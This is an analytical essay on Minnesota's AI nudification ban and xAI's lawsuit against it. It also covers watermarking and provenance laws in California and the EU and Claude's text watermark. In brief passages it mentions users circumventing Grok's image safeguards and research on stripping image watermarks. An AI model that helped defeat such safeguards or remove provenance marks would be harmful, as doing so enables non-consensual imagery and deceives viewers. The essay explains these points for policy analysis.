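The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users nudify images with it or nudifying images for them. It also bars anyone from advertising a service that does so. A nudified image shows an "intimate part" that the original image of an identifiable person did not show, and is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that person. The law takes its definition of an intimate part from the state's law on sexual offenses, which lists the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast.

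The law exempts services that require "technical skill", meaning a substantial use of a human creator's own technological or artistic skill and judgment. Photoshop is probably exempt. The exemption depends on what the service requires, so a one-click app is not exempt even if a professional designer uses it. A downloadable model might be exempt if users have to install it and train it on photographs of a particular person, but an app built on that model would not be if it did that work for them.

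The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person shown can also sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

HF 1606 leaves out several things that prosecutors and plaintiffs usually have to prove. A tool's owner can be liable without knowing about the image or being careless, even if the person shown did not object and nobody published the image. If a pupil uploads a classmate's picture to an app and keeps the result on his phone, the app's owner is liable.

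Legislators targeted the tool partly because of what three women told them in February 2026, as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) recounts. One man had nudified pictures of all three and of dozens of other women. He had been a trusted friend of one of them for more than 20 years and had taken a family photograph from her private Facebook account. RAINN, an anti-sexual-violence organization, told legislators that more than half of victims do not know who made the images. A law aimed only at the person who makes or posts an image does little for those victims.

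The bill passed with one vote against it. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology* calls it the first outright state ban, although Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at operators of nudification services. An EU ban on AI nudification apps began to apply on December 2, 2026.

### The lawsuit so far

Governor Tim Walz signed HF 1606 in early May, and it was due to take effect on August 1. xAI sued on July 27 and asked for an emergency order two days later. In his *Order* of July 31, Frank (2026) denied the request because a company that waits nearly three months does not seem to face immediate harm. The state pointed out that the challengers of Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, which had the same effective date, had sued early enough to get a ruling in July.

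On September 4 Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, again mainly because of the delay and the lack of irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he found "without hesitation" that the balance of equities favored the state. But AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits. xAI appealed the same day.

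On October 2, the Eighth Circuit granted an injunction for the duration of the appeal. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the one-sentence order gave no reasons. Judges who grant such an injunction normally think the appeal has a fair chance, so the order is a bad sign for the state, but it is not a ruling that the law is unconstitutional. The judges may simply have thought that a delay of under three months was excusable, unlike the 16 months Mary Franson waited before challenging Minnesota's election deepfake law.

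xAI had asked Frank to bar enforcement only against itself, although news reports describe the whole law as on hold. If the Eighth Circuit granted no more than xAI requested, the attorney general can still enforce the law against other companies. The appeal was still pending in early November, when Kosseff wrote in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (2026) that it might clarify how far the government can regulate AI.

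xAI and the state also disagree about what complying would cost. According to the state's brief, a company declaration describes image editing as a feature that xAI can turn off selectively. The state concludes that any harm to xAI is small and that the law is precisely aimed. That depends on what xAI would have to turn off. If it could remove only nudification, the state is right. If it could be safe only by turning off all editing of photographs of people, Minnesotans would also lose harmless uses such as restoring old family pictures.

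### Whose speech a generated image is

A picture is speech whether a person paints it or generates it with AI. But when a user writes a prompt and a company's model generates the picture, whose speech it is becomes harder to determine. The law professor Jeff Kosseff, in MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), says it could belong to the company, the user, or the people who receive the image. He includes recipients because the Supreme Court has long recognized a right to receive information. He expects courts to settle on some combination of the three.

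Minnesota argues that the images belong to the users. In its own complaint, xAI calls Grok Imagine a "tool" and its output "images and videos that users create". On this view, xAI has no speech of its own at stake. The state adds that xAI cannot assert its users' rights, because the company prohibits nudification and has sued users who got around its safeguards, which puts its interests at odds with theirs.

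xAI replies that it may bring a facial challenge on behalf of others. The state's answer about conflicting interests is convincing for users who want to make the images that xAI forbids. But HF 1606 may also cover images that xAI is happy to sell, such as a shirtless caricature of a politician. On those images, the company and its users want the same thing.

The state's argument would also not resolve the First Amendment problem. If a court agreed that the images are the users' speech and ruled that xAI was the wrong plaintiff, a user who wants to make a lawful image could still sue.

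Minnesota cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida case brought by the mother of a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The federal judge, Anne Conway, declined at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and she let product liability claims go ahead. But she also held that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, which supports xAI on the issue where Minnesota most needs support.

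xAI's own claim to be a speaker is weaker, because nobody at the company chooses what a particular picture will show. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a platform still expresses its own views when it leaves decisions about posts to an AI tool. An image generator's output is even further from its developers' own expression, since they do not know what users will request. The company does decide what the model will refuse to draw, which looks more like an editorial choice. HF 1606 interferes with that choice only by requiring more refusals.

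### A product or a kind of expression

The state next argues that HF 1606 regulates what a product can do, not what anyone says. It relies on cases about software that breaks the locks on copyrighted films. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that computer code can be speech but allowed an order against distributing a decryption program, because the order targeted what the program did. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), the D.C. Circuit compared selling such programs to selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores, which a law could ban without regulating reading.

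Unlike a decryption program, which is illegal whatever film it unlocks, a generator violates HF 1606 only if the picture it makes shows certain parts of a real person's body. An official has to look at the picture to know whether anyone broke the law. Courts usually call such a law content-based and apply strict scrutiny.

Minnesota has two replies. It first cites *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), in which the Supreme Court held that a rule can be content-neutral even if officials must read a sign to apply it. The rule in that case treated signs differently if they advertised something located elsewhere, so officials had to read a sign only to learn where the thing was, and the sign's subject did not matter. Minnesota also relies on cases that let cities restrict nude dancing because of its effects on a neighborhood, such as crime. This second reply seems weaker because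 the harm from a nudified photograph comes from what the picture shows.

The state's argument about scale is stronger. Grok Imagine is free, needs no skill and produces a result in seconds. xAI reports in its complaint that it suspended 50,000 accounts in 2026 and made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The state compares punishing individuals after the fact to putting out buckets instead of stopping the leak. This argument could matter even under strict scrutiny, because it explains why older laws would be less effective. Hawaii offered no such explanation for its election law.

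The skill exemption fits this argument, since a person who needs an hour of work in Photoshop will make fewer pictures than one who needs ten seconds. It fits much less well with the state's other argument, that the injury to dignity occurs as soon as the image exists. A skilled forger injures the person shown just as much, and perhaps more, because the picture may look better. The brief suggests that people can more easily recognize Photoshop work as fake, but it offers no evidence for this, and the exemption does not depend on it.

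### Lawful pictures that the law may cover

Suppose an online shop lets customers upload a photograph and see themselves in a swimsuit. The software adds a realistic picture of the customer's bare inner thighs, which the original did not show. The customer asked for it, and nobody else sees it. On a literal reading, the shop has violated HF 1606 and could owe up to $500,000 for each customer.

The state replies that the law is about control over one's own body, not nudity. A swimmer who poses in a Speedo has chosen to appear that way, unlike a fully dressed person whom software puts into one. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on consent, which the shop's customer gave and the statute does not mention.

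On consent, the state argues that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That answer is weak because the government normally needs a good reason to restrict one way of making a picture, even if another remains. The D.C. Circuit did accept a similar argument in *Green*, where a teacher who wanted to show film clips in class could use an ordinary DVD player instead of breaking the disc's digital lock. But the teacher could show the same film either way, while a patient who wants to see how she might look after breast surgery cannot photograph the result in advance.

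xAI's other main example is a politician shown as a shirtless strongman. Minnesota says the law exempts parody because no reasonable person would believe it. That is often true, but a realistic picture can make a satirical point. A picture of an overweight senator at the beach might be perfectly believable and still be a comment on his speech about personal discipline. Minnesota adds that a satirist can make the picture with a tool that needs skill, which would leave satire to people who can draw.

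In Masnick and Gellis's *strict scrutiny*, a collection of posts from the website Techdirt, Mike Masnick writes that people should shun nudification apps and their users, but calls Minnesota's law "ridiculously overbroad". His criticism of the wording has some merit, but it is less clear that the wording is enough for xAI to win a facial challenge. Under *Moody*, a law's unconstitutional applications must substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, and xAI has given no figures on how many lawful pictures the law would stop. Most of the pictures that worried legislators show women and children who never agreed to them.

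A Minnesota court could also reduce the problem by reading "intimate part" narrowly, which could remove swimsuits and bare male chests from the law. The attorney general wants the federal court to ask the Minnesota Supreme Court for its interpretation if the meaning is unclear. Adding a consent exception that legislators did not write would be much harder for a court.

### Why intimate fakes are easier to regulate than political ones

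The state has a stronger interest in stopping clip (d) than in stopping most political fakes, and the public loses less if the state succeeds. An election deepfake concerns a public question, so a judge has to worry that officials will suppress criticism, but a naked picture of a private person contributes nothing to public debate. Counter-speech also fails for such a picture, because proving it false does not undo the humiliation, whereas a candidate can answer clip (c), the fake confession, by proving it false. Kosseff likewise thinks that Minnesota has a stronger case than California had for its election law.

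State courts have upheld laws on genuine intimate images for similar reasons. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the defendant had used his former girlfriend's passwords to obtain an intimate video of her and then spread it. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state's law against spreading private sexual images without consent covered some protected speech, but upheld it because it passed strict scrutiny. The attorney general's brief overstates that holding when it cites the case for the proposition that such images are unprotected.

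In *People v. Austin* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court took the approach Minnesota now prefers. It treated a similar law as a content-neutral privacy rule and applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that the same picture could be lawful or unlawful depending on whether the person shown had agreed to its distribution. HF 1606 does not depend on consent, so it doesn't fit this reasoning well.

The *Casillas* court relied heavily on the limits in the older law, and HF 1606 has few of them.

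| | Law upheld in *Casillas* | HF 1606 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Intentionally spreading a private sexual image | Letting a user make a nudified image |
| State of mind about consent | Knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person shown did not consent | None required |
| Effect of consent | No offense | None |
| Main exceptions | Includes medical, educational and law enforcement purposes and matters of public interest | Services that require technical skill |

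Unlike a genuine nude image, a fake exposes nothing true about the person's body, so some of the reasoning about privacy does not carry over. But the victim suffers much the same humiliation and loss of control, particularly when viewers believe the picture. A fake also resembles defamation, because it falsely suggests that the person posed naked.

Cases on sexual images of children show how courts might handle this gap. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court removed protection from such images largely because making them requires abuse. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it protected virtual images that involve no real child, but noted that altered pictures of real children are closer to the images in *Ferber*. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), a man had put a girl's face on a picture of adults having sex. The Eighth Circuit declined to treat the picture as automatically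 unprotected because no child had been abused to make it, but upheld the prosecution under strict scrutiny.

*Anderson* helps both sides in xAI's case. Minnesota argues in its brief that AI-generated pornographic images of children have no First Amendment protection, which oversimplifies Eighth Circuit law. But the court found the interest in protecting a real child from such an image strong enough to satisfy the most demanding test. A law limited to realistic sexual images of identifiable people who had not consented would have a good chance of being upheld there, at least if it also required some fault.

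### Liability without knowledge

HF 1606's lack of any scienter requirement is probably its most serious weakness. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made it a crime for a bookseller to possess an obscene book, even if he did not know what was in it. The Court accepted that obscenity is unprotected, but reasoned that a bookseller who is liable for the contents of every book will stock only those he has read, so customers lose lawful books as well.

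*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) applied the same logic to threats. The state had convicted Billy Counterman of stalking a singer through hundreds of Facebook messages, and had to prove only that a reasonable person would find them threatening. The Supreme Court required proof that he was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his messages as threats of violence. True threats are unprotected, but without this requirement people would avoid lawful speech that comes close to a threat.

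The provider of an image generator would probably respond to strict liability as a cautious bookseller would. No filter is perfect, and MPR News quotes Kosseff as saying that a provider could be liable even if it "tried to stop the use". A provider that faces $500,000 for each failure will therefore block many lawful requests that resemble prohibited ones, or withdraw from the state. According to Kosseff's summary, xAI's position is that there is no business case for offering the technology in Minnesota on those terms.

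Minnesota can distinguish *Smith* in two ways. The weaker is that HF 1606 imposes civil penalties, not prison. *New York Times v. Sullivan* was also a civil case, and the Court thought a large damages award could discourage speech as much as a criminal law. The stronger is that a bookseller sells what somebody else has written, while xAI's model generates the picture, and xAI can test and change the model. Makers of other products are often liable for defects without any proof of fault.

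Courts have been reluctant to extend that kind of liability to expression. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product, though it suggested that a faulty aeronautical chart was different because people use it as a technical tool. Neither comparison settles how to treat a nudification app, which seems closer to the chart in how it works but closer to the book in what it produces.

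The state's brief relies on evidence of what xAI knew, arguing that the company can clearly identify and count illegal uses and "cannot play the proverbial ostrich". It also quotes *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court said that suing the distributor of file-sharing software may be the only practical way to stop mass copyright infringement. But the distributors in *Grokster* were liable because they had promoted their software for infringement. Both of the state's arguments amount to saying that xAI was at fault, which the law does not require the state to prove.

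Legislators could fix this by making a provider liable only if it markets a service for nudification, or if it knows that its model often nudifies people without their consent and recklessly fails to take reasonable precautions. The provider of an app advertised with the slogan "Undress Any Girl You Want", which RAINN quoted to legislators, would clearly be liable. A provider whose tool produced sexualized pictures on the scale researchers reported for Grok in January 2026 might be too. A provider that tested its model, blocked most requests and promptly fixed failures would not be liable. The state would have to spend more on investigations, but the providers that victims most need to reach would still be liable.

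### Section 230 and images the model makes

HF 1606 states that it does not alter the protections of Section 230. If Section 230 protects model providers from liability for their models' output, the law will have little effect on them. That protection depends on whether a provider counts as having helped create the output.

The best argument for immunity is that the user supplies both the photograph and the idea. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit protected services that offer neutral tools and held that a website loses immunity when it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal. The website required people seeking housing to state their sex and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. It lost immunity for those questions but kept it for what users wrote in a blank comments box.

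An image generator contributes more than a blank text box does. The user supplies a lawful photograph and a few words, and the model produces the illegal part, the realistic naked body. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, that looks like a material contribution. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point during argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), when he suggested that AI-generated poetry goes beyond selecting or organizing other people's content and would not be protected. His remark was not a ruling, but it fits the statute's text.

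The strength of the defense varies with what the company does.

| What the company does | Whether Section 230 probably protects it |
|---|---|
| Hosts a nudified image that a user made elsewhere | Yes, from most state claims |
| Hosts somebody else's nudification software for download | Possibly, since another party provided the software |
| Runs the model that generates the image | Probably not |

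According to AI Challenge Watch, xAI's complaint relies only on the First Amendment. Adding a Section 230 defense would be awkward, because the more xAI presents the images as its own expression, the harder it becomes to argue that someone else provided them. Presenting the images as the users' work would help with Section 230 but support Minnesota's argument that xAI has no speech of its own to defend. A company can plead both positions in the alternative, but a judge is unlikely to accept both for the same image.

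### A tool law for election deepfakes

A legislature might copy HF 1606 for elections by making providers liable whenever their software produces a realistic recording of a candidate saying something the candidate never said. Such a law would very probably be unconstitutional, because it would regulate political speech based on its content and would lack the features that make clip (d) a strong case for regulation.

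The main difficulty with holding a provider liable is that it cannot tell, when its tool generates a political recording, how the recording will be used. Kohls's imitation of Harris's voice became a labeled parody only when he gave the video its title. The same audio could have gone into a news report about deepfakes or an unlabeled attack ad. A nudified picture of a person who has not consented does harm in nearly every use, but a fake recording of a candidate deceives nobody until someone presents it as real. Punishing that person instead of the provider is an obvious alternative that restricts less speech.

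Even a law with a scienter requirement may be unconstitutional. Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes punishes only people with a guilty state of mind, but the law professor Alan Rozenshtein told Fortune that he was "almost positive" a court would strike it down. A law holding toolmakers liable without a scienter requirement would be harder to defend, and providers would probably respond by refusing all requests involving candidates. The law would then suppress far more satire than AB 2839 did, because it would stop satirists from making their videos in the first place.

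A narrower law might survive. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which gives people rights in their voice and likeness, also makes a company liable for offering a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorization. That test does not depend on politics, and it excludes general-purpose generators, so it would not reach most of the software that people could use to make clip (c).

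Legislators could also make a provider liable for knowingly helping someone deceive voters about how to vote. If a customer told a voice-cloning company that he wanted an imitation of Biden to keep people from voting, and the company made clip (b) anyway, its claim to be a neutral toolmaker would be weak. But the state would first need a valid law against the robocall itself, and the Eighth Circuit's ruling on lies about voting makes that uncertain in Minnesota. Such a law would also seldom apply, because few customers would admit their purpose.

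## Watermarks and provenance data, and the laws that require them

Minnesota's HF 1606 would make a model provider financially liable for what its users create. A much milder law could require the provider's software to mark every file it makes so that others can later check where the file came from. California and the European Union began requiring such marks on August 2, 2026. The mark can be provenance data, a watermark or both.

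### How provenance data works

The main standard for provenance data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. If a campaign uses an image generator that follows this standard to make a picture of a crowd, the software writes a short record of which tool made the file, when, and whether it created the picture from scratch or altered an existing one. It computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that would differ if the picture were changed at all, and adds it to the record. It then signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only the provider should hold. A certificate from a recognized authority links the matching public key to the provider's name.

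To check the file, a viewer opens it in software that supports the standard. The software computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the record. It then uses the public key to confirm who signed the record and checks that the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts. If anyone has changed the picture or the record since it was signed, the check fails. When someone crops or retouches the picture in an editing program that supports the standard, the program adds its own signed entry, so a viewer can see each edit.

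A valid signature proves that a particular tool signed the record, but not that the picture shows a real event. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6 III camera after a photographer showed that it could sign an inauthentic picture.

The more common problem is losing the record, which is stored in the file alongside the picture. Many services discard such data when they compress or convert an upload. The viewer gets no warning, because the file now looks like the billions of pictures that never had a record. As TechInformed explains, C2PA makes tampering evident but does not prevent the data from being removed. The coalition's remedy is to combine the signed record with a watermark or a fingerprint, a compact description of the picture that software can look up. If a service drops the record, the watermark or fingerprint can lead a viewer to a copy of the record stored elsewhere.

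### How a watermark works

The best-known watermark is Google's SynthID, which covers text, photos, audio and video, as United Nations University notes. For images, Google DeepMind trains two neural networks together. The first hides a signal by making tiny changes across the whole picture, and the second tries to read that signal, even after ordinary processing such as compression or resizing. Training continues until the second network can read the signal reliably and people cannot see it. For audio, the software turns the sound into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, and marks that. For video, it marks each frame. The signal is part of the picture or sound, so it remains when a service removes the metadata.

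Processing damages the signal a little, so a detector's designers have to decide how many errors to allow. A simplified watermark might have 48 bits, each a 0 or a 1. The detector reads 48 bits from a picture, compares them with the expected pattern and reports a watermark if at least 40 match.

An unmarked picture has no pattern, so each bit matches half the time, like a coin toss. Of the about 281 trillion possible sequences of 48 tosses (2 to the power of 48), about 465 million contain 40 or more heads. An unmarked picture therefore has about a 1.7 in a million chance of passing.

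A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more marked pictures. The last column of this table is for marked pictures in which processing had a 10% chance of corrupting each bit.

| Matches required | Unmarked pictures that pass by chance | Damaged marked pictures that the detector still finds |
|---|---|---|
| 36 of 48 | About 359 in a million | 99.9% |
| 40 of 48 | About 1.7 in a million | 95% |
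| 44 of 48 | Fewer than one in a billion | 47% |

The calculation assumes that bits read from unmarked pictures behave like independent, fair coin tosses. Bits from real pictures may not, so a provider also has to test its detector on a large collection of genuine photographs.

### Why general deepfake detectors raise more false alarms

A general deepfake classifier looks for traces of AI generation in the media itself, so it can examine a fake from any source, with or without a mark. But it makes many more mistakes than checking for a mark does. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine posts, and a platform runs it on a million posts of which 1% are fake. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 fakes and 9,900 of the 990,000 genuine posts, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

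As fakes get rarer, genuine posts make up a larger share of the posts the classifier flags. If one post in 10,000 is fake, the same classifier finds 90 fakes and wrongly flags about 10,000 genuine posts.

The 48-bit watermark detector, with its threshold at 40, would wrongly flag about two of the 990,000 genuine posts. But it finds only the fakes that carry its mark. If half of the 10,000 fakes do, and the detector finds 95% of those, it catches 4,750 and misses 5,250. A platform could reasonably label posts automatically when the watermark detector finds a mark, but a person should review the classifier's flags before the platform labels those posts.

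The 90% figure is also too high for some classifiers. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested open-source classifiers on deepfakes that had circulated in 2024. For video, a standard measure of accuracy was about half what it had been in earlier tests. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) still judged such methods too immature to satisfy EU law.

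### How robust and how common the marks are

Watermarks survive ordinary processing much better than deliberate attempts to remove them. In *UnMarker*, Kassis and Hengartner (2025) attacked several image watermarks from the research literature, and the detector for the most resistant one then found its mark in only 43% of the images. A watermark can therefore help catch careless users even if a skilled forger can remove it.

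Providers publish few comparable figures about their own marks. The European code requires signatories to measure error rates after ordinary processing and after deliberate attacks, and regulators can ask for the documentation, but the code sets no maximum error rate. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video evidence, had asked for stronger text in several areas, including public reporting.

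Before the new laws, *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch et al., 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38%. The number of marked files was already large, however, because Google had put SynthID on more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025.

Adoption has grown since then. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the part of its code on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2026 the list did not include xAI or Midjourney, whose image generators are popular. Both must still follow the law itself if they offer their generators in the EU.

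A file is harder to check when nobody knows which company's tool made it. Any software that supports C2PA can read a C2PA record, but a watermark detector needs the right key. If two companies use unrelated watermarks, one company's detector will find the other's mark only by chance, or 1.7 times in a million in the example above. A journalist with a suspicious video might have to try 20 detectors, which would raise the chance of a false alarm to about 33 in a million.

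Sharing a system reduces this problem. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, Eleven Labs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in spreading watermarking tools that use SynthID. The European code also requires signatories to make their detectors work together by February 2, 2027. They can do this with a common way of sending queries, a shared detector, or a readable signpost in the file that tells software which detector to use.

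### Why a missing mark proves nothing

A picture may have no detectable mark because it is genuine, the tool that made it adds none, a service dropped the record, or the viewer used the wrong detector. Suppose again that 10,000 posts in a million are fake, and that a detector finds marks on 3,000 of the fakes. Of the 997,000 posts without a detected mark, 7,000 are fake. Learning that a post has no detected mark therefore lowers the estimated chance that it is fake only from 1% to 0.7%.

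That matters for clip (c), the fake confession, because its maker has a strong reason to choose a tool that leaves no mark. As with visible labels, people may then find the video more convincing because it has no mark.

Tools that produce unmarked media will remain available because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, and no later law can recall the copies already downloaded. A company that runs a generator on its own servers can add a mark before the user receives the file, but users who run the software themselves control that step. The European code encourages providers to build watermarking into the model itself, which helps when users are merely careless. For open-source models, however, it requires only that the documentation warn users against removing provenance data.

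The same gap affects clip (d), the nudified photograph. A mark could help an investigator find out which app made it, if the app adds marks, but like a visible label it would do little for the victim. For clip (b), the Biden robocall, a watermark would have had to survive transmission over a telephone line, and the voters who answered had no file to check. The watermark might have helped investigators identify the voice software sooner. Clip (a), the Harris parody, would carry a hidden record confirming what its title already implied.

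### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. AB 853 then postponed the act's start to August 2, 2026 (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2025), and added duties for platforms, sites that host models, and camera makers. SB 1000, which took effect on September 30, 2026, rewrote much of the act again, so descriptions of the law from August 2026 are out of date.

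SB 942 originally covered only providers with more than a million monthly users. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California, whatever its size. It exempts video games that contain no user-generated content and, until 2029, systems that mainly serve as assistive technology for people with disabilities.

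A covered provider must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio that its system creates or alters. The duty does not cover text, or minor changes such as cropping and brightening. Under the text of SB 1000, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, the mark must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The provider must also offer a free tool that reads these marks, or direct users to another company's. SB 1000 dropped SB 942's requirement that providers give users the option of a visible label.

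Neither technique easily satisfies the act by itself. The mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", which ordinary C2PA data is not. It must also comply or work with widely recognized industry standards, and the European code's drafters found such standards for signed metadata but not yet for making different watermarks work together. The act lets the mark convey its information through a link to a permanent website, so a watermark that holds only an identifier and leads to a signed record could meet both conditions. The phrase "to the extent it is technically feasible" gives providers some leeway, although a court may have to decide how much.

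The act deals with downloadable models through the companies that license and host them. If a provider knows that a licensee has changed its system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the license or notify the licensee. A notified licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. Providers do not have to monitor licensees. From January 1, 2027, hosting sites may not knowingly offer a generative system that lacks the required marks (Mayer Brown, 2025). The word "knowingly" limits this rule considerably, because a site that hosts many models will not have tested each one.

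On the same day, a companion law, AB 2713, revised large platforms' duty to show users the provenance data they find and not to knowingly remove it. The duty covers only data that fits widely adopted standards and, according to the CalMatters (2026) text of the law, starts on January 1, 2027. A California Legislature analysis describes the plan as having AI developers disclose that their content is "fake", camera makers disclose that theirs is "real", and platforms show both disclosures to users.

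Only the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue for violations. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so one that lasts a year costs about $1.8 million. That is a minor expense for the largest providers but could ruin a student who puts an image generator online.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act applies to text as well as images, audio and video. Providers must ensure that their systems' output carries a machine-readable mark and is detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Companies and other organizations that use AI to make a deepfake have a separate duty to disclose this visibly. For obviously satirical or artistic work, the disclosure must not hamper people's enjoyment of it, which is a less strict rule than AB 2839's label for satire. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3%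 of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The code of practice spells out what providers should do to meet their legal duties. They don't have to follow the code, but they must still meet those duties. The European Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to comply, while a company that chooses another way has to show national authorities that its own measures work.

The code's central rule is that images, audio and video need both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because its drafters concluded that no single technique is yet good enough. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short passages need no watermark. Signatories must offer the public a free way to detect their marks, but they may limit text detectors to verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers, because text watermarks are less reliable.

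WITNESS objected that an earlier draft gave no privacy guidance for signed metadata, the most widely used kind of mark. A detailed record might reveal who made a video, which is a serious concern for anyone who films abuses by a government and uses AI to blur faces. The final code is a little better, since it recommends that richer metadata leave out privacy-sensitive information.

The experts who led the drafting of the provider rules called them "aligned" with California's, according to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*. The main dates are as follows.

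| Date | Where | What begins |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | California | Hidden marks and a free checking tool, for providers with over a million monthly users |
| August 2, 2026 | EU | Marks on the output of new systems, and visible disclosure of deepfakes |
| September 30, 2026 | California | The revised marking duties, for providers of any size |
| December 2, 2026 | EU | Marks on the output of systems that were on the market before August 2 |
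| January 1, 2027 | California | Duties for large platforms and for sites that host downloadable models |
| February 2, 2027 | EU | Detectors that work together, for signatories of the code |
| January 1, 2028 | California | Duties for makers of cameras and other recording devices |

The December date comes from Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*. That date passed only days ago, so it is too early to know how many older systems now comply.

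### The watermark in Claude's text

In August 2026 Anthropic, an American company, announced that new Claude models would watermark their text and that the files they produce would carry C2PA records. According to its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, this applies wherever people use the new models. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives EU law as the reason and explains that the company does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

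The method is a version of Google's SynthID for text. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well. For example, both "overcast" and "grey" fit after "The weather today was cold and". Normally the model picks between such words using a random number. The watermark replaces that number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding few words. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether they match those the key would have produced.

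The arithmetic resembles that of the image watermark. If, to simplify, each choice is between two equally good words, text written by a person will agree with the key about half the time. In a short email with ten such choices, all ten will agree by chance in one of every 1,024 emails written by people, which is far too often to justify accusing a writer. A long essay contains many more choices, so it gives a much clearer result. Factual statements and computer code leave less room for choice, so they carry less of the watermark.

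Critics objected mostly to what the watermark covers. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, argues that it flags text Claude has only proofread, which the act exempts, while an article written entirely by AI can appear without a label. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) also reports that Anthropic warned that proofreading or formatting alone might trigger a detection.

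Anthropic's longer explanation, published the day after Stan's article, addresses part of this. Proofreading changes few words, so there may be too little of the watermark to detect. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a translated essay is fully marked even if a person wrote the original. Anthropic concedes that the watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, so a teacher would be wrong to treat a detection as proof of cheating.

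Stan's point about the unlabeled article concerns a different rule. The act requires a visible label on AI-written text about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An article exempted this way might still carry the hidden watermark.

Experts reject other critics' claim that watermarking would make AI writing worse, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. Anthropic cites a test in which Google served watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini model and found no statistically significant difference in their ratings. Massin, on behalf of Google, warns that too many overlapping labels and legal notices could make it harder for people to find the context they need. This worry seems better founded, at least for visible labels.

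### Commercial disclosure or compelled speech

The First Amendment does not limit the European Union, and an American company that marks its output because of European law is not following an American government's order. Users who dislike Claude's watermark therefore have no constitutional claim against Anthropic. California's act is subject to the First Amendment because a state enacted it.

Josh Becker, the state senator behind the act, compared the marks to a "nutrition list" of what went into the content, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content*. The comparison suggests that courts should apply *Zauderer*, the lenient test for factual disclosures about goods and services, which the Supreme Court later read narrowly in *NIFLA*. The test fits well in some ways, because the required facts describe the provider's own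 product and nobody can reasonably dispute the name of a program or the date it made a file. A hidden mark also takes up no room in the picture, unlike the warnings on soda advertisements or the label in AB 2839.

But unlike a nutrition label on a package, this mark goes inside something a user wants to say, such as a political cartoon, which is not an advertisement for the generator. Christopher Kohls could argue that California makes his videos carry a message he did not choose. *Riley* would give him some support, since it treats compelled facts much like compelled opinions. The state could reply that people see the mark only if they look for it, and that they would attribute it to the software rather than to Kohls. A court might conclude that the mark is closer to a serial number than to speech. That seems the better view for a record that viewers do not see.

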